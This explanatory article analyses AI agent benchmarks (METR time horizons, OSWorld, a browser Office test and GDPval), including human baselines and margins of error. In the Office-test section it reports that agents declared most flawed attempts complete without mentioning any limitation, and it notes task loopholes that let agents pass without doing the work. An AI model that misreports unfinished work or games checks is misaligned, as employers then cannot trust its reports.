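An eight-hour time horizon doesn't make an agent reliable either, since it fails half of the eight-hour tasks. Most working days consist of several shorter tasks, on which the agent does better, but each one is another chance to fail. The agent in the example has an 86% chance of completing a one-hour task. If it does eight in a day and its failures are independent, it gets all eight right on only 29% of days.

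The failures are partly predictable. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon alone doesn't show which tasks belong to which group.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of someone already working on the project. A job that takes an experienced employee eight hours might take a newcomer several days, and METR would measure its length by the newcomer's time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would therefore probably fail at that job.

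METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and don't require dealing with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It also found that time horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

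The technology writer Ramez Naam has tried to measure the difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on this internal work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the internal horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

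Those multiples are rough because METR had not measured the horizons used for comparison. Naam estimated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Some of the internal requests may also have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by the estimation method alone, and it is in the direction METR's own results on messy tasks would suggest.

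### Time Horizon 1.1

METR's first set of tasks soon became too easy for AI agents because most of the tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the originals had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let agents pass without doing the work. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31.

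METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 long tasks, and the other 26 have estimated times. The earlier set had measured times for six of its 14 long tasks. If the estimates for the 26 tasks are too high, the agents' horizons are too long, and no one could detect the mistake from the agents' results.

The new tasks changed the estimated rate of progress:

| Models included | Doubling time, earlier tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
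|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely differs because METR did not retest the oldest models and used their earlier estimates in both columns. The choice of starting year has a large effect. Horizons become about 3.6 times as long each year if they double every 197 days, and about 17 times as long if they double every 89 days.

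Trends that start later are less certain because they depend on fewer models. METR's margin of error for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days. The faster growth came from lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. But horizons also grew faster after 2023 on the old tasks.

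### The far end of the curve

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point, including plenty that the agent usually fails. The strongest agents of early 2026 succeeded on most of the tasks in the set. Their 50% point therefore depended on a small number of long tasks, most of them without measured human times. The margins of error grew accordingly:

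| Model | 50% horizon | Margin of error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | METR |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

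The last row comes from METR researcher Ajeya Cotra. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra advises against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. It would be compatible with an agent that completes half of all tasks lasting most of a working day, or half of those lasting more than a week.

These margins reflect the chance selection of tasks and variation between runs. METR's choice of statistical method also adds uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. METR made the correction in March, so the first five rows of the table, which date from January, don't include it.

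Critics argue that the time horizon is too noisy to rank models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that the margins of error for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly the better model. The overlap overstates the problem somewhat, because both models did the same tasks, and an unusually easy selection would raise both estimates without changing their order. The criticism is stronger when people treat a single new model's horizon as evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down.

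The long tasks provide direct evidence that doesn't depend on the curve. The set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. This is strong evidence that an agent can sometimes do more than a day's worth of well-specified programming but often can't repeat the success.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. When it published the notice, it had no time horizons for some recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

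METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The new set can measure longer horizons, but its human times are mostly estimates, a weakness it shares with the earlier long tasks.

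The result, a work week of about 40 hours, may be longer than most of METR's own researchers would have guessed at the start of the year, judging by Cotra's forecast. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but Cotra raised it to more than 100 hours after seeing Opus 4.6. The result falls between the two forecasts, though it comes from different tasks.

Cotra also questions whether human time is still a good measure of difficulty for tasks this long. A one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and a project that would take one person years is almost always made up of smaller pieces. If an agent can reliably finish 80-hour pieces, and other agents can plan the work and keep records, a team of agents might complete projects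 of any length.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task. The boundary is less clear for large software projects. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a whole team would need, which would give less credit for work that is long only because there is a lot of it.

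### How accurate are the human times?

Every horizon depends on how long people take, because METR measures a task's length in human time. It usually calculates that length from only a few successful attempts by people. For 29% of the tasks, it has too few successes or no usable measurement, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

Leaving out people's failed attempts probably makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish in three hours and two others are still stuck after six, METR's method gives a length of three hours, although a typical person would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with failed attempts included, and the agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

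METR thinks its times probably err in the other direction, overestimating what a professional would need, because its contractors have less background knowledge than someone doing equivalent work in a regular job. Correcting for that would shorten the horizons. The first correction concerns how long METR's contractors would need, while this one concerns how long an experienced employee would need.

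ErnestScribbler also tested how far uncertainty in the human times could change the results. Including this uncertainty widened the margins of error by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't affect the rate of growth.

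The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any statement that an agent has reached a horizon of, say, eight hours. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then have shorter recorded times than average contractors would have produced, and the newest agents' horizons would be too short compared with those of older agents. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data and asked METR for more.

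### Comparing agents with human success rates

The 50% in METR's usual measure is a convenient point on the curve, unrelated to how often people succeed. METR's contractors also failed some tasks, and failed more often on long ones, because they gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours. A logistic curve fitted to their attempts falls to 50% at a task length of about 98 minutes and to 22% at 16 hours. Measured the way agents are, the contractors would have a time horizon of about 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's original 2 hours 17 minutes.

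A reanalysis of METR's data from early 2026 therefore compares each agent with the human success rate at every task length. Its human-relative horizon is the length at which the agent's curve crosses the human curve. Below that length the agent is more reliable than METR's contractors, and above it they are more reliable than the agent. If the agent has horizon h₁ and slope b₁, and the people have horizon h₂ and slope b₂, the crossing point H follows from setting the two curves equal:

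log₂ H = (b₁ log₂ h₁ − b₂ log₂ h₂) / (b₁ − b₂)

GPT-5's success rate fell faster than the contractors' as tasks got longer, with a slope of 0.58 against 0.39. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and the contractors' was 98, so the two success rates would be equal on tasks of about four and a half hours. Below that length GPT-5 was more reliable, even on tasks well beyond its 50% horizon, because the contractors also failed most of those tasks.

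The human-relative horizon was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's later coding model, and 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, almost the same as the human slope, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. A small change in either curve therefore produces a very large change in the result.

The analysis warns against reading much into that number. Its more useful finding is that the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 was above the human curve across the whole range of METR's tasks, so under METR's conditions the model was on average more reliable than the people METR paid to do them.

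That finding depends heavily on how well the people performed. As a check, better-motivated people were assumed to succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. This cut the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 to 35.9 minutes, slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 39.4 minutes. Opus 4.5, which had beaten the people at every task length, now lost to them on tasks longer than about half an hour.

METR gives its human success rates little weight because it thinks the contractors did not have strong enough incentives to succeed. METR mainly wanted to know how long the tasks take, and it paid extra for speed or success. A contractor stuck on a hard task may sensibly give up and move on to another, while an employee would usually have to keep going or ask for help.

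The eight-hour limit lowers the human success rate further. Someone who needed nine hours counted as a failure, though an employer would normally let that person finish the next morning. The limit affects long tasks most, which would make the human success rate fall too steeply as tasks get longer. The 22% success rate at 16 hours is therefore a poor measure of what professionals could do with enough time, and the assumed 50% may be more accurate.

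The human-relative horizon relies on differences between individual agents' slopes. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on 11 of 12 measures, a model with the same slope for every agent was better at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting than METR's model with separate slopes. Some of the difference between 0.58 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for Opus 4.5 may therefore be noise.

The analysis projected that agents would be more reliable than METR's contractors at every task length by around the middle of 2026. Using its curves for stronger human performance moved that date back by months rather than years. These projections extrapolate from a few noisy data points and were sensitive to which early models the analysis included.

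Measuring how often humans complete these tasks would require people with good reasons to finish and enough time to do so. This gets harder as tasks get longer, since four attempts at a 40-hour task take about a month of one professional's working time. An expert can estimate how long such a task would take, but that doesn't provide a human success rate to compare with the agent's. The work-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra therefore mostly compares the agent with estimated human effort, and does not show how many professionals would have completed the same tasks.

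## Operating office software: OSWorld and browser tests

OSWorld is a benchmark of everyday tasks in desktop programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Unlike SWE-bench Verified, it has a measured human score of 72.4%. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% and surpassed human performance. The human score came from students who were new to the software and worked on an earlier version of the tasks.

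### How a script checks the work

In *OSWorld* (2024), Xie, Zhang and colleagues describe 369 tasks, most based on forums, tutorials and how-to sites. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after every attempt. The machine runs Linux and mostly free programs, such as the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. About a quarter of the tasks involve more than one program.

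In one OSWorld task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom. The agent gets the request and a screenshot, and replies with an action such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. It then sees the new screen and chooses its next action, and so on until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature. To pass one of these, the agent must declare it impossible.

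When the agent stops, a script fetches the relevant part of the computer's final state, such as a saved file or the browser's cookies, and scores the agent only on whether it matches what the task requires. In the spreadsheet task, the script checks that the zoom level has gone down. Epoch AI, which reviewed the tasks one by one, points out that an agent could therefore pass by zooming out to an unusable 10%.

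Other scripts are too strict. One task is to find rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires the time to be noon on both days, which isn't in the instructions. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors.

It also found that about 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and that in another 30% a short program can replace much of the clicking. A high OSWorld score therefore partly reflects coding ability. Xie and colleagues had already noticed that agents did relatively well on tasks of this kind, such as force-closing a program, while people were better at visual tasks, such as removing highlighting from a document.

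### Who scored 72.4%

The human testers were computer science students with basic software skills. According to Xie and colleagues, they had not seen the tasks or the software before. The researchers timed each task and recorded whether the student completed it correctly. The median time was 112 seconds, but many tasks took 15 minutes or more. In describing the human test, Xie and colleagues don't mention the number of students, their pay or a time limit, which is less than *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to report.

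The human score of 72.36% equals 267 successes in 369 tasks. The scores for the five categories of software also convert to whole numbers of successes, which add up to 267. This suggests that the human score counts one student's result per task. If so, it can't be used to measure how much people's performance on the same task varies.

Why the students failed more than a quarter of the tasks is uncertain, because Xie and colleagues didn't sort the failures by cause. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of ambiguous requests, broken tasks and students who lacked the motivation to finish hard ones. The timings fit the last explanation to some extent:

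| Time the task took people | Human success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 84.9% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 81.1% |
| More than 3 minutes | 49.6% |

The slowest group of tasks accounts for more than half of all failures. But the researchers grouped tasks by how long people took, so an easy task could have ended up in that group because a student got stuck on it.

Unfamiliar software probably slowed the students down, but there is little sign that it caused most of the failures. They scored 73.5% in the category with GIMP and a code editor, and 70.5% in the one with Chrome, which most computer science students must have used. Xie and colleagues mention careless mistakes in repetitive work, such as copying, pasting and editing many cells, as another cause.

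Ambiguous requests probably hurt newcomers more than experienced office workers. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on several slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could reasonably work out what the user wanted. They found that people more familiar with the usual standards for slides, images or code were less likely to consider a request hopelessly ambiguous. Someone who prepares presentations every week would therefore probably have scored higher than the students, though nobody knows by how much.

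### From 12% to 75%

The best agent in the original OSWorld paper, built on GPT-4, scored 12.2% in April 2024. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (January 2025) reported 38.1% for the company's new agent, up from a previous best of 22.0%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4.

Agent S3 passed 72.4% before GPT-5.4 did. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists it at 72.6% in December 2025. Agent S3 got that score by making ten attempts at every task and choosing among them. With a single attempt, it scored 66.0%.

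The tasks and the testing conditions changed during this period, so the rise does not come only from better models. In July 2025, the OSWorld team released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, which changed most of the instructions and scripts. Fixing a broken task can raise scores even if the agents have not improved. The effect may not have been large, since OpenAI's agent scored only about 31% when the team tested it on the new version, though other conditions may have differed too.

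Agents also got more steps. The original experiments allowed 15 per task, while most of the recent ones allow 100. On the official leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

Screenshot resolution had a similar effect. OpenAI first reported a score of 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model before GPT-5.4. With a new setting that kept screenshots at their original resolution, the same model scored 74.0%, which moved it from below the human score to above it. The change is fair, since the students presumably had a sharp screen, but it shows how much a comparison with people can depend on one setting.

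The human score stayed the same throughout. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement gives the 2024 paper as its source. OpenAI therefore compared GPT-5.4's score on the corrected tasks with the students' score on the uncorrected ones. If the corrections removed impossible requirements, the students would have done better on the corrected version too.

### How much a lead of 2.6 points means

Even with identical tasks, GPT-5.4's lead over the students would be too small to say much about office software in general. OSWorld's tasks are a sample of the many things people do on computers, and another sample of the same size would have given somewhat different scores. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error, a measure of this chance variation, is

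√(p(1 − p) / n)

Most testers leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, which leaves 361. With that many tasks, GPT-5.4's score of 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 361), or about 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.5 points, either way. GPT-5.4's interval therefore runs from 70.5% to 79.5%, which includes the human score.

The human score also has a margin of error, about 4.6 points either way. If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the margin of error on their difference would be about 6.4 points, more than twice GPT-5.4's lead.

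This is too pessimistic if both sides did nearly the same tasks, because an unusually easy selection would have helped both. The margin then depends on how many tasks one side passed and the other failed. If their results differed on a fifth of the tasks, the margin would be about 4.6 points, and if they differed on only a tenth, just over three. Either way, a lead of 2.6 points could easily be chance. That lead amounts to nine tasks, and Epoch AI estimates that about 36 of the 361 tasks have serious errors.

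The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but the researchers picked them for being popular, useful and varied. The uncertainty about other office work is therefore larger than calculated.

### OSWorld-Verified in 2026

Later agents lead the students by more than chance can explain. On the official leaderboard in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%. Fable 5's lead of 13.6 points is well outside the margin of error of about 5.8 points for separate samples. The highest score, 90.2%, came from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also write code to carry out its actions.

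Developers' own tests give similar figures. R&D World lists 85.0% for Fable 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%. Because roughly a tenth of the tasks are broken, scores near 90% leave little room to improve, and a one- or two-point difference between models means almost nothing.

On these short tasks, the best agents are clearly more accurate than students who are new to the software, but how they compare with experienced users is still unknown. The results also don't show how dependable the agents are, because most leaderboard entries come from a single run. Calculating pass^k, the share of tasks an agent solves in all k attempts, requires repeated runs.

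Speed was a serious weakness until recently. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents could need tens of minutes for tasks that take people a few minutes, and called the agents practically unusable for that reason.

### Longer tasks: OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to submit a reimbursement claim in an expense system, and another is to fill out a student visa application. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original benchmark.

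A script checks an average of 27 points per task and produces two scores. The strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent got every point right, while the partial score gives credit for each point separately. The table shows some of the highest results that Steel.dev has collected from several sources, with an older model for comparison.

| Agent | Partial score | Strict score | Tested by |
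|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with changed tasks and grading |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed | Google, best of three runs on the offline tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
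| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's developers |

The order of the top few agents is unreliable because the testing conditions differ so much. The gap between the two columns is more informative. Fable 5.1 completed about 42% of the tasks and earned an average of about 62% of the credit on the others. Whether partly finished work is useful depends on the job, since a half-edited report saves a colleague some time but an expense claim with one wrong amount may be returned.

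GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is close to the human 72.4% only by coincidence. The human score is the share of short tasks that students completed in full, while Astra's is a partial-credit score on much longer tasks. Steel.dev reports how long humans take on OSWorld 2.0 but not how often they succeed, so its scores can't show whether agents have reached human level.

The times show that agents are no longer slower than people. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median time for people is more than twice Astra's, although the human figure covers all the tasks and Astra often left something undone.

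*OSWorld2.0*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the agents of mid-2026 rarely failed because they couldn't operate a program or write code. More often, they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their results. These mistakes are less likely in the original OSWorld, where most tasks take fewer than ten steps.

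### Excel, Word and PowerPoint in a browser

Most offices use Microsoft's programs rather than LibreOffice. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The firm had planned to release the test as a benchmark, but published its findings instead because the best models scored so close to the maximum.

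Each agent gets a short brief and some Office files in a real OneDrive folder. It sees the files only as screenshots and changes them only by clicking and typing. It can't read a spreadsheet from the web page's code because Office draws much of its interface as an image. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with 50 more if the agent must produce a second file, and every task has a two-hour limit.

A fixed program then opens the saved files and checks them item by item, without using an AI model. In an example from the article, the brief asks for the June total in cell C5 of a spreadsheet. The program checks that C5 contains 200 and that the agent hasn't changed any other cell. Agents get partial credit, so an agent that gets one item wrong still earns most of the task's points.

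GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the points they lost came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, the three OpenAI models scored between 99.5% and 99.9%, and Opus 5.5 scored 100%, so it must have earned only about half the points on the two line tasks. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder in several ways, but found no fair tasks that separated the best models by their skill with the browser.

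Clicking and typing caused most of the failures in the original OSWorld experiments but are no longer much of a problem. Five models, including Terra, Sol and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading remains a problem, and caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely.

Agents rarely reported these errors. They had been instructed to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, agents reported 349 (87%) as done without mentioning any limitation. This percentage covers only flawed attempts, so it doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes. But an employer can't rely on an agent's own report to find the files that need correcting. If an agent reads 1,350 as 1,850 and types the wrong number into a budget, the file will look finished and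 the agent will probably say that it is.

Running the task again is a weak safeguard. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt. Comparing several runs would not reveal these errors. To find them, a person has to check the file against the original documents, or a program has to check it if the right values are known in advance.

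Artificial Analysis also gave the models the same tasks with code tools instead of the browser. The best models scored two to three points higher, and their costs fell by half or more. Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 per attempt in the browser and $0.94 with code, while Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code. Working through the screen as a person does is therefore mainly useful when an agent can't access the files directly.

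Astra and Sol take about 1.5 minutes per task, Opus 5.5 takes 7.8 minutes, and the weaker MiMo-V2.6-Pro takes an hour. Artificial Analysis calculated these times from how much text each model produces and how fast it usually produces it, so they exclude time spent waiting for web pages to respond.

No people attempted the 52 tasks. Office workers also misread numbers and overlook parts of a brief, and a careful one might score above or below 98% under this grader. People would probably find it easier to follow a drawn line, but that is also a guess. The result shows that the test is saturated for the best agents, but not whether they match or outperform people.

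The tasks also needed answers that a program could check. A program can check whether a total is correct or a heading is in the right place, but not whether a report is convincing or a slide deck is fit to show a client. In GDPval, professionals judge those qualities.

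## Documents compared by professionals: GDPval

In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional documents, an expert compares an agent's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, experts rated the best agent's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, the best figure was 84.9%. Both figures include ties, so a human as good as the professionals would score above 50%.

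### How OpenAI built the benchmark

OpenAI named the benchmark after gross domestic product (GDP) and drew its tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Within each sector, OpenAI selected the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if tasks that GPT-4o classified as digital made up at least 60% of its work. The 44 selected occupations include lawyers, nurses, accountants, film editors and concierges.

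Professionals from these occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task has a request, usually with input files, and a finished deliverable. Human reviewers checked each task an average of five times. OpenAI published the requests and input files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the paper's results come from those 220.

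Half of the public tasks take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours. The professionals reported these times themselves, and reviewers corrected them. At median wages, the typical public task is worth about $175.

These professionals are a demanding comparison group, and they also had an advantage over the agents. The person who wrote each request had also done the work behind it, so they knew exactly what the request meant. Patwardhan and colleagues report no test in which a second professional did the same task from the request alone, so nobody knows how often another expert would match the first.

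### One task from brief to verdict

A poster for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, also titled *GDPval*, includes a complete request. The agent is to act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, which offers a secondary membership that lets people stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge team needs a written standard operating procedure that shows staff how to enter these members' reservations.

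The request comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing screenshots of the booking software. The agent must combine them into an easy-to-follow PDF with professional branding that works in print and on screen. To do this well, it has to put the steps in the right order, match each screenshot to its step and produce pages the club could give to its staff.

An expert in the same occupation then receives the request, the two Word files and the competing PDFs, unlabeled. The expert ranks the PDFs, with ties allowed, and explains the ranking in writing. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. For each task, OpenAI collected three deliverables from every model and had three experts grade each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

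The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a model's work might have judged it more harshly or more generously, and the paper doesn't measure this effect.

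### Results and parity

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in the original paper. Later figures come from OpenAI's own comparisons:

| Model | Wins or ties | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | Brand and Burnham, February 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | Brand and Burnham, February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | OpenAI, April 2026 |
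| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | OpenAI, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | OpenAI, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | OpenAI, April 2026 |

The April figures are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). If they cover the 220 public tasks, each has a margin of error of roughly five points, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. The rise since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

The ICLR poster reports that the top model won or tied about 74% of comparisons, and it describes several models as above the "50% parity line". But 50% is not parity on this measure, because it counts ties as wins. An agent that wins 45 of 100 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 30 has a win rate of 45%, but it scores 70% on wins or ties, and 57.5% if a tie counts as half a win.

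Suppose two equally good humans tie in 25% of comparisons. Each wins half of the rest, or 37.5%, so each scores 62.5% on wins or ties.

| Measure | The agent | Each of two equal humans |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 45% | 37.5% |
| Wins, with ties as half | 57.5% | 50% |
| Wins or ties | 70% | 62.5% |

The agent is 7.5 points above parity on every measure, but a reader who compared its 70% rate of wins or ties with a 50% line would think it led by 20 points. If a share t of comparisons are ties, parity on wins or ties is (1 + t)/2. With a quarter of comparisons tied, an agent that scored 55% would be above the 50% line but below parity, which would be 62.5%.

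*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), gives separate figures for wins and ties. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, so its combined score of 74% was well above parity, which was 57% at that tie rate. GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%, so its score of 71% was also above parity, which was 60.5%.

An agent is above parity if it wins more comparisons than it loses. OpenAI's April table doesn't separate wins from ties, but GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it was above parity unless about 70% or more were ties, which is very unlikely given the earlier tie rates. Claude Opus 4.1 lost more than half of its comparisons in 2025, so it was below parity whatever its tie rate.

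OpenAI's later launch announcements contain no new comparison with professionals. The July announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives scores on GDPval-AA, a version in which models compete only with each other. The results tables published with GPT-6 Astra in September have no GDPval row.

### File formats and failures

In 2025, agents did much worse on plain text than on formatted files. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. GPT-5's win rate was 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder suspects that neat layout impressed the graders even when the content was no better than the professional's.

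Patwardhan and colleagues caution that text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so they may have been harder for the models. Another of their experiments gives The Decoder's explanation some support. The researchers told GPT-5 to turn every page into an image and inspect it before submitting. Stray black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, because the researchers also told the model to check its deliverable against the request.

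GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mainly because they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to deliver promised files, ignored the input data or used the wrong format. All the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

Work that lost a comparison could still be usable. OpenAI asked other experts to rate how serious GPT-5's losses were, and they most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's deliverable was the better one. The experts rated the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, including about 3% for catastrophic work, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

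The paper's cost analysis gives GPT-5 a win rate of 39.0%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. Three percent of those losses is just under 2% of all deliverables. The true share could be higher, because nobody rated how serious the mistakes were in work that won or tied. An employer might accept a rate of about 2% for sales presentations but not for care plans.

### How far experts and AI graders agree

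To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable, agreement is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Opposite preferences score 0 for agreement, and a tie paired with a preference scores 0.5. Average agreement between two experts was 70.8%, but two graders who gave out 45% wins, 25% ties and 30% losses at random would still average 54%.

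Some disagreement is unavoidable when two deliverables are about equally good, and the experts agreed most about weak models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a professional's. Random disagreement can't explain scores as high as GPT-5.5's, because it pulls every model's score towards 50% when ties count as half. But a bias shared by most graders, such as giving too much weight to layout, could raise scores. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what OpenAI does to make graders judge as a paying customer would.

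OpenAI also trained an AI grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Its average agreement with the experts was 65.7%, five points below the experts' agreement with each other. Random verdicts would reach 54%, so the grader's advantage over chance was about 70% of the experts'. It agreed with the experts less about the strongest OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own work. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that require internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts to grade the work.

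### Scores without a human comparison

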